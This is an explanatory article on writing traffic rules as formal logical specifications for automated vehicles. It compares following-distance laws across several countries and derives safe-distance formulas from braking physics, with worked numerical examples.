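# Formal specifications for autonomous driving behaviour, with the minimum following distance as the worked example

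## What a formal specification of driving behaviour is

A formal specification of driving behaviour is a rule about driving, stated in mathematics or logic so exactly that every recorded drive either satisfies it or does not. Engineers write such rules for automated vehicles, whose software lacks a human driver's common sense. Legislators, by contrast, wrote most rules of the road in ordinary language, for people, and left police officers and judges to decide what the words require in a particular case.

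Suppose two people know a car's speed and its distance in metres from the car in front. If the rule is "keep a safe distance", they can disagree about whether the driver followed it without either making a mistake, because the rule doesn't define "safe". If the rule is instead "keep a gap of at least the distance you cover in two seconds", they can both double the speed in metres per second, compare the result with the measured gap and reach the same verdict. They may still disagree about whether two seconds is a sensible figure.

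French law contains a two-second rule, but the German road traffic regulation (the Straßenverkehrsordnung, or StVO) requires a "sufficient distance", one that lets the driver stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows or stops. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules fuzzy and open to interpretation. According to Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, the rules are usually imprecise because courts have to be able to judge cases for which evidence is missing. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so the evidence needed to apply a precise rule is much more likely to exist.

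### From a recorded drive to a verdict

The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose behaviour the specification governs, and the lead vehicle is the one directly ahead of it in the same lane. The gap is the distance from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper. The time gap, in seconds, is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. The minimum following distance is the smallest gap that a given rule allows in a given situation, so different rules can set different minimums in the same situation.

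A trace is a time-stamped record of the positions, speeds and other measured states of the vehicles in a drive. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about one moment of a trace, such as "in the same lane". Even simple predicates need a definition in terms of measurements. Maierhofer and colleagues, for example, count one vehicle as in front of another when its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. A checker is a program that takes a trace and a formal specification and reports whether the trace complies.

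Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) with a gap of 42 metres to the vehicle ahead. The two-second rule requires a gap of at least 2 × 25 = 50 metres, so the vehicle violates the rule at that moment by 8 metres. Its time gap is 42 ÷ 25 = 1.68 seconds.

A checker repeats this for every moment of the trace. Suppose that the gap was 42 metres because another car had just cut in, that this car holds a steady 25 metres per second, and that the ego vehicle slows gently for three seconds to open the gap again:

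| Time (s) | Ego speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Gap large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 42.0 | 50 | no |
| 1 | 24 | 42.5 | 48 | no |
| 2 | 23 | 44.0 | 46 | no |
| 3 | 22 | 46.5 | 44 | yes |
| 4 | 22 | 49.5 | 44 | yes |

The speeds and gaps are the trace, and the last column holds the value of one predicate at each moment. (Usage varies. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, call the measured record a "run" and keep the word "trace" for the sequence of yes and no.)

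A checker is software and can be wrong. It is sound if every drive it passes complies with the specification, and complete if it passes every drive that complies. One property is not enough without the other, because a checker that rejects every drive is sound and one that passes every drive is complete. Rizaldi and colleagues proved both properties for their safe-distance checker, using a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

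A rule written in logical notation can still be inexact. Two people could read the formula "always safe-distance" and disagree about what distance is safe. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore separate codification from concretisation. Codification turns the legal sentence into a logical formula, but may leave terms such as "safe distance" or "overtaking" undefined. Concretisation gives each of those terms a definition that a program can evaluate from positions, speeds and accelerations. They consider codification the less challenging step, and argue that a rule that has only been codified is still unclear.

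### Rules that extend over time

In the table, the predicate is false at three moments and true at two. Whether the drive as a whole complied depends on when the rule requires the predicate to hold. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating when a predicate must hold. It adds operators about time to the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→).

The operator "always", with the symbol □ or the letter G (for "globally"), requires a statement to hold at every moment from now on. "Eventually", with the symbol ◇ or the letter F (for "finally" or "future"), requires it to hold at some moment from now on. A time interval below the operator restricts it, so that ◇ with the interval [0,3] means "at some moment within the next three seconds". Writing *d* for the gap and *v* for the ego vehicle's speed, one can put three different demands on the drive in the table:

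- □ (d ≥ 2v): the gap is always large enough. The drive fails, at the very first moment.
- ◇ (d ≥ 2v): the gap is large enough at some time. The drive passes.
- □ (cut-in → ◇<sub>[0,3]</sub> (d ≥ 2v)): whenever another vehicle starts to cut in, the gap is large enough at some moment within three seconds. The drive passes here too.

A driver who opened the gap for an instant and then closed it again would satisfy the last formula, though hardly anyone would want that to count. Maierhofer and colleagues also allow three seconds for recovery after a cut-in, but their rule requires the safe distance to hold whenever the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane and has not begun a cut-in during the past three seconds. After those three seconds, the driver must therefore keep the safe distance continuously. Expressing this rule takes a backward-looking operator, "once", which requires a statement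 to have held at some earlier moment.

Their formula has a form common to many formal road rules, which is that at all times, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds. Esterle and colleagues use this form throughout, written □ (premise → conclusion), and put legal exceptions into the premise. The formula counts as satisfied whenever the premise is false, so a vehicle alone on the road complies with every rule about following distance. A high compliance rate may therefore mean only that the situation covered by the rule seldom arose.

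*Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, reviews the temporal logics used in the literature. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the order of events, as in "if a pedestrian is on the road, slow down until she reaches the sidewalk", but not a duration such as three seconds. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on measured quantities, such as speed as a function of time, and can also grade a result, so that missing the required gap by 8 metres scores worse than missing it by one. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL was the preferred logic for road rules in the work they reviewed.

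### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide rules about behaviour over time into two classes, which Leslie Lamport described informally in 1977. A safety rule requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness rule requires that something good eventually happens. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates both with traffic lights. The safety rule is that the north-south and east-west lights are never green together, and the liveness rule is that a red light eventually turns green. A driver waiting at a light that is stuck on red cannot tell whether it is broken or just slow.

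*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) supplied the formal definitions of safety and liveness. When behaviour breaks a safety rule, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The two-second rule with "always" in front is a safety rule, because the 42-metre gap at time zero breaks it however large the gap becomes later. A liveness rule can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far. "The vehicle eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness rule, because the vehicle may still arrive however long the journey has lasted.

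Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule. If a rule requires an adequate gap within three seconds of a cut-in, a vehicle that misses the deadline has violated it, and no later braking can undo the violation. A pure liveness rule can be violated only over an endless recording, and every recording ends. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluate their formulas over finite traces, so "eventually" with no stated interval means "before the trace ends". This gives a definite answer, but a vehicle that was about to comply can fail if the recording stops a second too early.

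Many rules have both a safety part and a liveness part, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule of this general type is a combination of the two. For example, "slow down until you have stopped" combines the safety rule "do not cease slowing before you have stopped" with the liveness rule "eventually stop".

The usual argument for liveness rules is that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety rule, as the newsletter Computer Things observes of software. This holds for following distance, because the two-second rule requires a gap of zero metres at zero speed, so a parked car always satisfies it. The argument is too strong for traffic codes as a whole, because some safety rules forbid standing still, such as the German ban on stopping on motorways.

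A rule is called a "safety" specification if it has the form "at no time does the undesired thing happen", regardless of how much harm a violation does. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of "stay in lane for all times", which is a safety specification even though changing lanes is acceptable in many situations and necessary in some.

### Three questions about a rule

Saying that a vehicle "follows the rules" may mean that one recorded drive complied, or that every drive the vehicle could ever make will comply. Checking a recorded drive is called monitoring, and it requires a trace of the drive and a checker. Establishing compliance for every possible drive is called formal verification. Mehdipour and colleagues distinguish the two by what each has to cover. Monitoring evaluates one concrete course of events, whereas verification reasons about all possible ones and so needs a model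 of the vehicle and its surroundings, including what other drivers might do and what errors the sensors might make. Verification requires methods of proof because no number of compliant recordings can guarantee that every possible drive will comply.

Or they may mean that the vehicle drives as it ought to, which depends on whether the rule is right. A vehicle could be proved to always keep a two-second gap and still run into the car ahead on an icy road, because the gap it needs depends on how hard each vehicle can brake. Alpern and Schneider remarked of their own definitions that it seems naive to hope for a proof of their correctness, since "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. "Sufficient distance" is not well defined either. One can prove that a checker matches a formula, but whether the formula matches the purpose of the law remains a matter of judgement.

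Answering one of these questions can help answer another. Maierhofer and colleagues ran their rules over recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from German motorways, and about 63 per cent kept the safe distance as the formula defines it. That figure answers the question about recorded drives, but it doesn't show whether more than a third of these drivers followed dangerously closely or the formula is stricter than German law. Someone has to decide that on other grounds. Esterle and colleagues got a more straightforward result when they tried their rules on a public dataset and found errors in their own predicates.

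The check in the worked example took one multiplication and one comparison per moment, but that arithmetic does not explain why the factor is two. This suggests that arriving at the right rule is generally harder than checking a finished one, though this claim still needs testing. It would be false if legal texts mostly supplied exact numbers, or if measuring gaps and working out which vehicle is in which lane turned out to be harder than choosing the rule.

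### Who uses formal specifications

Developers of automated vehicles build the rules into the software that plans the vehicle's path. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, note that a rule written as an inequality, such as their example of following distance (d ≥ d<sub>min</sub>), can go directly into the planner as a constraint. For rules that a vehicle may break under certain conditions, developers add a penalty that the planner weighs against other aims.

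Test engineers use the same languages to describe dangerous situations. The standard ISO 34502 derives critical test scenarios from risk factors in perception, traffic conditions and vehicle control. Most descriptions of such scenarios combine ordinary language with numerical ranges. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes the alternative of writing the scenarios in a formal language, which gives each one an exact meaning and lets software process it.

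Regulators can make exact requirements a condition of approving a vehicle. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations bind the participating countries, has already adopted such requirements for how closely certain partly automated vehicles may follow another car. Manufacturers are responsible for meeting these requirements, whereas ordinary traffic rules apply to drivers.

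Courts and insurers want to know what happened on a particular drive. Rizaldi and colleagues name legal accountability and clear requirements for engineers as their two motives. For accountability, they envision a black box that records the movements of the ego vehicle and nearby road users, so that a checker can establish afterwards whether the vehicle followed the rules.

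## Deciding whether a road rule is precise enough

Before turning a road rule into a formal specification, an engineer has to find out how precisely the law states it. Some rules need little more than translation into notation. Others leave undefined the quantity that a checker would have to compute, and an engineer who defines it is deciding a legal question, even if she doesn't mean to.

A rule is precise enough for a checker if it meets four requirements:

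- Every term refers to something that one can measure or look up, such as a speed, a position, a vehicle's permitted weight or the colour of a light.
- The rule fixes every threshold, either as a number or as a formula with measurable inputs.
- The rule lists the conditions under which it applies, and all its exceptions.
- Reaching a verdict takes no judgement about what the driver intended or whether she acted reasonably.

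These kinds of imprecision overlap. A "reasonable distance", for example, has no fixed threshold and also calls for judgement. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. An engineer can supply a missing threshold by choosing a number and defending it, but an incomplete list of exceptions is harder to repair because nobody can be sure what is missing.

The German regulation's minimum following distance for heavy vehicles meets all four requirements. On a motorway, the driver of a bus or of a lorry over 3.5 tonnes must keep at least 50 metres behind the vehicle ahead when travelling faster than 50 km/h. Weight, road type, speed and gap can all be taken from records, and comparing them with the rule shows whether the driver complied. Meeting the four requirements does not make a rule safe, since a rule that let every vehicle follow at one metre would also meet them.

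### The same duty in different legal texts

Article 13(5) of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic codes, places a general duty on drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. The article sets no threshold, because it doesn't specify how hard the vehicle ahead might brake or how quickly the driver behind has to respond. Once someone supplies those values, physics determines whether the two vehicles would have collided, so applying the rule doesn't require judging the driver's good sense.

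The German duty in § 4 of the StVO is similar, with the added difficulty that it applies only "as a rule" and the text does not list the exceptions. According to *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a commentary from the German legal publisher Haufe, the StVO has no exact rule on the gap apart from the 50-metre minimum for heavy vehicles.

American wording is further from a formula. Section 21703 of the California Vehicle Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, forbids following "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", with due regard for speed, traffic and the condition of the roadway. The Iowa Legislature's *Following too closely* (2021) has almost the same sentence. Both list factors to consider but assign them no weights. Braking data alone cannot determine the required distance, because the standard is how a prudent person would drive. That person might accept a slight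 risk of collision in dense traffic, or leave more room than is physically necessary behind a swaying trailer.

France replaced a qualitative rule for cars with a numeric one. The older article, quoted in an answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, required a "sufficient" distance, as the Vienna Convention does, and gave no figure for cars. A decree of November 2001 added the figure. The current text, reproduced by the construction-safety body OPPBTP in *Article R412-12 du Code de la route*, defines the safe distance as the distance the vehicle covers in "at least two seconds".

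The two-second rule comes close to meeting all four requirements, but cut-ins are a problem. In *Question écrite n° 70198*, the deputy Jean Besson asked the government how anyone could apply the new rule when another car can slip into the gap. The ministry replied that the driver behind must then take suitable action to restore a sufficient distance, and that an officer on the spot would have seen what happened, but it gave no time limit. German safety guidance from BGN, an accident insurer, allows three seconds to restore the distance on the motorway, as does the formula of Maierhofer and colleagues. Without a time limit, a checker that applied the French article literally would fail a driver the instant another car cut in.

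The words "at least" raise a different doubt. Suppose a driver keeps exactly two seconds on an icy road and could not have stopped in time. She has complied if the article defines a sufficient distance as two seconds, but perhaps not if two seconds is only a minimum and the driver can be required to leave more. In *Question écrite n° 73515*, the deputy Hervé Morin passed on a complaint that assumes the first reading. It said that 73 metres at 130 km/h was enough to avoid a ticket, although some driving experts thought 170 metres necessary. If the second reading is right, the article contains an exact rule and an open one, and a specification can capture only the exact one without further choices.

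The French article requires heavy vehicles to keep at least 50 metres apart outside built-up areas. It applies to vehicles over 3.5 tonnes or longer than 7 metres that follow one another "at the same speed", and it lists exceptions, including military convoys and national police units. The rule resembles the German one, but taken literally it would hardly ever apply to a recorded drive, because two lorries measured at 80.0 and 80.3 km/h are not travelling at the same speed. Whoever formalises it therefore has to choose a tolerance. Summaries are not reliable enough to replace the legal wording. *Distances et vitesse*, a leaflet from the French government's traffic information service, Bison Futé, joins the weight and length conditions with "and" instead of "or", which would exempt a five-tonne lorry six metres long.

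Austrian law shows how an exact number can depend on an inexact category. Its 50-metre rule applies between vehicles with "larger longitudinal dimensions", such as lorries and buses. In JUSLINE's *RS UVS Steiermark 2004/05/19 30.11-31/2004* (2004), an entry in an Austrian legal database, a tribunal held that a lorry 6.75 metres long did not belong in that category because it was only about half as long as the longest lorry the law allows. The paragraph containing the 50-metre rule, in JUSLINE's *§ 18 StVO 1960*, also has a provision on trams that breaks nearly every requirement. A driver who does not *intend* to overtake a tram must keep a distance *appropriate* to the road and the weather, and at least *about* 20 metres.

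In the United Kingdom, the two-second rule is exact but is not law. *Distance entre Véhicules* (2010), a survey carried out in 2007 and 2008 by the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR), found that the Highway Code gives the rule as advice, although many of the code's other rules are legal duties. Police can bring a careless driving charge against a driver who follows too closely, and that offence is judged by the standard of a careful and competent driver.

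| Text | Measurable terms | Fixed thresholds | Listed conditions | No judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Art. 13(5) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| StVO § 4, general duty | yes | no | no ("as a rule") | mostly |
| StVO § 4, 50 m for heavy vehicles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Code de la route R412-12, two seconds | yes | yes | no (cut-ins) | yes |
| Code de la route R412-12, 50 m for heavy vehicles | yes | no ("same speed") | yes | yes |
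| California Vehicle Code 21703 | partly | no | no | no |
| UK Highway Code, two seconds (advice only) | yes | yes | no (cut-ins) | yes |

Only the German rule for heavy vehicles meets every requirement as it stands. Each French rule needs one small addition. The Vienna and German duties need values for braking and reaction, and the Californian one needs a decision about what prudence means.

### When the fines are exact and the duty is not

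German courts and authorities could not work with "sufficient" alone, so they have attached numbers to it. The best known is half the speedometer reading in metres, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. The official table of fines grades penalties by tenths of this distance, and fines start when the gap falls below five tenths, which is a quarter of the speedometer reading. Haufe lists two further figures from court decisions.

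| Figure | What it decides | Time gap | Gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speedometer reading | Courts' rule of thumb for a sufficient gap | 1.8 s | 50 m |
| 1.5 seconds | Smallest safe gap on a fast road | 1.5 s | 42 m |
| A quarter of the speedometer reading | Where fines begin | 0.9 s | 25 m |
| 0.8 seconds | Below this, the gap counts as dangerous to others | 0.8 s | 22 m |

The fine table is close to a formal specification already. At the time of CEDR's survey, fines ran from €25 to €250, with a three-month driving ban at the top of the scale. At higher speeds, an official needed only the speed and the gap to find the right row, while below 80 km/h it also mattered whether the driver had endangered anyone. But the table does not make the duty itself equally precise. A driver who follows at 35 metres at 100 km/h is well short of the half-speedometer value and also below 1.5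 seconds, but the table has no fine for him. The table does not determine whether he has broken § 4, because it only sets when the state punishes and how severely.

Of the 15 countries in CEDR's summary table, eight had a numerical threshold for penalties, five had none, and the entries for Denmark and Iceland were unclear. For cars, Austria's threshold was 0.4 seconds, Finland and the Netherlands used one second, and France used two. At 130 km/h, the Austrian threshold is a gap of 14 metres and the French one is 72 metres. Austrian drivers are unlikely to need only a fifth of the gap that French drivers need, and Austrian driving schools also teach two seconds. A low threshold may instead mark the gap at which the authorities are sure enough to punish a driver, and CEDR notes that most countries found their distance rules hard to enforce. A checker built on the Austrian penalty threshold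 would therefore pass a great deal of driving that breaches the legal duty in Austria.

France set an exact two-second following distance but enforced it only roughly. When André Aschieri (2002), in *Question écrite n° 73000*, asked how officers would assess the two seconds, the ministry replied that they stopped drivers in flagrant cases. An observer can check the interval by timing how long the second car takes to reach a tree or post after the first car passes it. Automatic checks were feasible in the short term only in tunnels. A later government answer, also in the records of the Assemblée nationale, reported that about one in four drivers broke the rule, and more than half did in dense traffic. The rule could stand despite these violations because hardly any of them led to a penalty. A checker that flags every violation applies the same rule far more strictly than the police did.

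### Other rules of the road

A speed limit is easy to check, but it is only part of the law on speed. In the StVO, which the German government publishes on Gesetze im Internet, the limit of 50 km/h in built-up areas is a maximum that applies "even under the most favourable circumstances". Drivers must also adapt their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, so the right speed may be 30 km/h or less. Near children, older people and others who need help, they must slow down and be ready to brake so that any danger to them is ruled out. They must also not drive so slowly "without good reason" that they obstruct traffic. A checker can therefore establish that a car doing 55 km/h broke a 50 km/h limit, but it cannot determine from the limit alone whether a car doing 48 km/h in fog also broke the law.

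The table below applies the four requirements to eight common rules, in the form they typically take.

| Rule | What a checker can settle | What stays open | Precise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Speed against the number on the sign | The appropriate speed below the limit | Yes, as a ceiling |
| Red light | Whether the vehicle crossed the stop line on red | Emergencies, a police officer's signals | Nearly |
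| Solid line | Whether a wheel crossed the line | Getting past an obstacle that blocks the lane | Nearly |
| Stopping for a school bus (US) | Whether the vehicle stood still while the red lights flashed | How far from the bus it has to stop, where the law gives no figure | Nearly |
| Giving way | Who has priority | How much the other driver may have to slow down | Partly |
| Overtaking | Lane markings, signs, speeds | Whether it is safe to start | Partly |
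| Not impeding traffic | Speed, length of the queue behind | What counts as a good reason | No |
| Due care | Very little | What a careful driver would have done | No |

The rules near the top are exact because they refer to a painted line, a lamp or a number. A rule on a closely related subject can be less exact. Dutch law requires drivers to stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not "reasonably" possible. An engineer could make this rule about as exact as the red-light rule by replacing "reasonably" with a maximum deceleration, but she would have to choose the number herself.

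Rules on giving way specify who must yield more exactly than how they must do it. In the Netherlands, traffic from the right goes first at a junction, except that drivers on an unpaved road give way to those on a paved one, and everybody gives way to trams. These rules are easy to formalise. Drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing, changing lanes or pulling out, must give way to all other traffic, but the statutes did not specify whether this duty prevails when it conflicts with the ordinary priority rules. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that it does, so a formalisation based on the statutes alone would have lacked that rule.

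Overtaking rules are harder to test against when the law doesn't define "safe to overtake" precisely. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system by Bhuiyan that encodes the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and determines whether it is safe to overtake. Bhuiyan evaluated the system by simulating overtaking manoeuvres and asking domain experts to interpret the outcome, to make sure the results were correct. If the law had defined "safe to overtake" by a formula, a second calculation would have been enough to check them.

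Californian police have already stopped one of Google's automated test cars under the rule against impeding traffic, when it was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped its test cars at 25 mph for safety on certain roads. Californian law forbids driving so slowly as to block the "normal and reasonable" movement of traffic, unless safe operation requires it, and Google had presumably thought that safety required the low speed.

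Due care is the least exact of the eight. One French version requires drivers to be constantly in a state and position to carry out their manoeuvres conveniently and without delay. In *Question écrite n° 73738*, the deputy Marc Le Fur complained that this was vague and led to excessive fines and needless litigation. He said the code should list the dangerous behaviours instead.

There seems to be no published count of how many provisions of an entire traffic code are precise enough to formalise. The common claim that few are precise enough is based on samples, and samples differ. The main Dutch traffic regulations contain openly vague terms in only about half a dozen places, such as keeping right "as much as possible", using the hard shoulder in an "emergency" and making "unnecessary" noise. In a dozen or more others, the words are clear to people but hard for a machine to apply. For instance,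 road users may not cut through a motorised funeral procession, which a machine would have to recognise from camera images. If the Dutch regulations are typical, vague wording is less common than engineers' complaints suggest, and perception accounts for more of the difficulty.

### Why legislators leave rules open

Traffic law is more concrete than most law because strangers have to coordinate at speed, with no time to work out from first principles who should go first. Legislators had reasons for using vague words where they did.

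One reason for a vague legal standard is the shortage of evidence that Maierhofer and colleagues point to. A court usually hears a case months later, from witnesses who did not measure anything. If the law required 41.7 metres, the prosecution would have to prove that the gap was smaller, and a witness who saw one car "right on the bumper" of another could not help much. If the law required only a "sufficient distance", that testimony may be enough.

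The other reason is that nobody can list all situations in advance. Dutch law therefore has a general rule, Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic on the road, or may do so. It covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule forbids. It also overrides the specific rules when obeying them would itself create danger or obstruction, since the Act ranks above the regulations that contain them. This matters for the four requirements because every exact Dutch rule has an unwritten exception, "unless this would cause danger", so none of them has a complete list of exceptions. Dutch criminal law also excuses a violation that is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, as when someone drives carefully through a red light to get an injured person to hospital. A rule can therefore be judged precise enough only when read by itself, and a "violation"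 reported by a checker is a violation of that rule alone, which a court might still excuse.

Court decisions define some of the open terms, but slowly and case by case. Dutch motorists are liable for almost any collision with a cyclist or pedestrian unless they can prove force majeure, and they have to anticipate other people's mistakes. One court noted that unlit bicycles are common enough after dark in a big city such as Amsterdam. A driver can learn from that, but to turn it into a predicate, someone would have to decide which cities count as big and how many unlit cyclists to expect on a given street.

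### Exact rules for machines that record everything

The argument from missing evidence is much weaker for an automated vehicle, because the vehicle keeps its own record. Roadside equipment can also record some of this evidence for human drivers. In one Austrian case on JUSLINE, officers used a video measuring system to allege that a lorry had kept a distance of 25 metres where the law required 50. Unlike a court, an automated vehicle also has to choose its next action, and its software can't calculate a following distance from the word "sufficient". If the law doesn't set a number, the manufacturer will, and two manufacturers may choose different numbers without disclosing them.

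Better recording does not weaken the argument from unforeseeable situations, because a perfect trace can still show a situation that the rule's author did not foresee. Exact rules can also prohibit harmless behaviour. According to the tribunal that ruled on the 6.75-metre lorry, the Austrian 50-metre rule between long vehicles exists so that other drivers can overtake them one at a time and queues do not form. In a motorway case on JUSLINE, a checker would have reported only the violation, but the tribunal found that the breach lacked the kind of wrong this rule is meant to prevent, and it weighed only mitigating circumstances when it considered the penalty.

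A manufacturer can comply with a vague rule without defining its terms. It does not have to know exactly where "sufficient" begins if its cars keep a distance that any court would accept. This works when no other vague rule forbids too much caution. The Google car was subject to such a rule, against obstructing traffic, and came closer to breaking it as the engineers made the car more cautious. Following distance has a milder form of this problem, because longer gaps reduce the traffic a lane can carry. At one vehicle every two seconds, a lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, which CEDR gives as the theoretical capacity of a Dutch motorway lane. Actual traffic reached about 2,300, or one vehicle every 1.6 seconds. If every driver kept two seconds, the lane would carry at least a fifth less traffic.

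Keeping the vague duty and adding exact standards for machines seems better than choosing between them. The general duty would still cover cases no one foresaw, and regulators and industry could agree on a published number that software could compute and courts could check. The two could conflict, and a manufacturer that had kept to the number would certainly argue that it had done enough. This is a real drawback, though manufacturers already face it whenever they choose a number privately. The case for an exact standard is strongest where the duty depends on physical quantities, as in the Vienna and German rules on following distance, and weakest for due care, where a list of forbidden behaviours would always be incomplete.

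## Deriving a minimum following distance from the legal text

Before a checker can apply the Vienna Convention's duty to keep a "sufficient distance", someone has to turn that duty into a distance in metres. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) shows how to do this, using the theorem prover Isabelle. A theorem prover accepts a user's proof only if every step follows from the definitions and from results it has already checked.

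Rizaldi and colleagues call the Convention's definition of a safe distance descriptive. It requires the distance to be large enough to avoid a collision if the lead vehicle brakes fully, but does not specify how large that is. A prescriptive definition gives a formula for calculating the distance, so that it can be compared with the actual gap.

A computer can also check a descriptive definition by calculating how both vehicles would move if they braked now and looking for a moment of contact. Rizaldi and colleagues built a checker that does this. But this only gives a yes or no for one gap. A planner that has to decide how far to drop back needs the minimum itself, and so does anyone who wants to see how the minimum depends on speed or brakes.

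### Braking, stopping and colliding

The model represents each vehicle as a point on a line, the front bumper for the ego vehicle and the rear bumper for the lead vehicle. The ego vehicle has speed v<sub>e</sub> and braking strength b<sub>e</sub>, and the lead vehicle has v<sub>l</sub> and b<sub>l</sub>. Braking strength is the speed a vehicle loses per second under full braking, in metres per second squared. (Rizaldi and colleagues write it as a negative acceleration, so some signs in their formulas differ.) The lead vehicle starts braking fully at time zero, and for now so does the ego vehicle.

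For a vehicle that starts at speed v and brakes with constant strength b:

- its speed after t seconds is v − bt
- the distance it has covered by then is vt − ½bt²
- its stopping time, when the speed reaches zero, is v/b
- its stopping distance, which follows from putting the stopping time into the distance formula, is v²/(2b).

An ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 10 m/s² stops in 3 seconds, after 45 metres. At twice the speed, it would need four times the distance.

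The distance formula holds only until the vehicle stops. After that, the term −½bt² would make the vehicle move backwards, so the model keeps it at its stopping point. This correction turns one equation into four, because each vehicle may be moving or stationary at the moment of contact.

Rizaldi and colleagues then define a collision as occurring if, at some time from zero onwards, the ego vehicle's front bumper and the lead vehicle's rear bumper are at the same position, so touching counts as a collision. The ego vehicle starts behind and both vehicles move continuously, so the ego vehicle cannot get past the lead vehicle without the two bumpers being at the same position at some moment.

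The words "at some time" make this definition descriptive because they refer to infinitely many future moments. A prescriptive definition may use only the gap, speeds and braking strengths known at the start. Computer algebra systems can in principle remove such a phrase automatically. But with seven variables, the formula seemed too complex for the proof-producing procedure that Rizaldi and colleagues considered, so they removed the phrase by hand, dividing the problem into cases according to where the ego vehicle stops.

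### Where the ego vehicle stops

The ego vehicle can stop in three places relative to the lead vehicle:

- **Short of where the lead vehicle's rear bumper was when braking began.** No collision is possible, because the lead vehicle never moves backwards and the ego vehicle never reaches its starting position. This happens when the gap is larger than the ego vehicle's stopping distance.
- **Level with the lead vehicle's stopping point or beyond it.** A collision is certain, because the ego vehicle could get there only by passing through the lead vehicle.
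- **On the stretch of road between the lead vehicle's starting and stopping positions.** The lead vehicle has left this stretch by the time it stops, but the ego vehicle may get there too early.

This last situation is safe for most combinations of speeds and brakes, since the ego vehicle comes to rest behind the lead vehicle. In those cases, the minimum following distance is the difference between the two stopping distances. The following example is an exception.

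Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the lead vehicle, 7 metres ahead, travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². The ego vehicle would stop after 45 metres. The lead vehicle needs 40 metres to stop, so its rear bumper would come to rest at 47 metres. Judging by the stopping points, the ego vehicle ends up 2 metres behind.

| Time (s) | Ego front bumper (m) | Lead rear bumper (m) | Space between them (m) |
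|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 13.75 | 16.375 | 2.625 |
| 1 | 25 | 24.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 37 | −3 |
| 3 | 45 | 44.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 45 | 47 | 2 |

The negative numbers mean that the calculated positions overlap. Real vehicles would have collided after about 0.9 seconds, with the ego vehicle still travelling about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h) faster than the lead vehicle. They would therefore never reach the calculated final gap of 2 metres.

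The gap between the vehicles shrinks while the ego vehicle is faster and grows once it is slower, so it is smallest when their speeds are equal. The ego vehicle starts 10 m/s faster and brakes 5 m/s² harder than the lead vehicle, so the speeds match after 2 seconds. During that time, the gap shrinks by an average of 5 m/s, or 10 metres in total. To avoid a collision, the initial gap must therefore be larger than 10 metres, although the stopping distances differ by only 45 − 40 = 5 metres.

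The speeds are equal after (v<sub>e</sub> − v<sub>l</sub>)/(b<sub>e</sub> − b<sub>l</sub>) seconds, and the average closing speed until then is (v<sub>e</sub> − v<sub>l</sub>)/2. Multiplying the two gives (v<sub>e</sub> − v<sub>l</sub>)²/(2(b<sub>e</sub> − b<sub>l</sub>)), which might be called the catch-up distance.

This reasoning works only if both vehicles are still moving when their speeds become equal. This happens exactly when the ego vehicle starts faster but would stop sooner. In this example, it would stop after 3 seconds and the vehicle ahead after 4. Otherwise, the vehicles are closest either at the start or after both have stopped, and comparing their stopping points is enough.

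When the ego vehicle has stronger brakes than the lead vehicle, comparing their stopping points can miss a collision, because the ego vehicle's calculated stopping point can be behind the lead vehicle's even if the two make contact earlier. The strong brakes do not cause the collision. With brakes as weak as the lead vehicle's, the ego vehicle would need a gap of 50 metres.

### The resulting rule

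The analysis gives three distances:

| Distance | Formula | When to compare the gap with it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's stopping distance | v<sub>e</sub>²/(2b<sub>e</sub>) | Always; a larger gap is safe whatever the lead vehicle does | 45 m |
| Catch-up distance | (v<sub>e</sub> − v<sub>l</sub>)²/(2(b<sub>e</sub> − b<sub>l</sub>)) | If the ego vehicle is faster but would stop sooner | 10 m |
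| Difference in stopping distances | v<sub>e</sub>²/(2b<sub>e</sub>) − v<sub>l</sub>²/(2b<sub>l</sub>) | In all other situations | 5 m (does not apply) |

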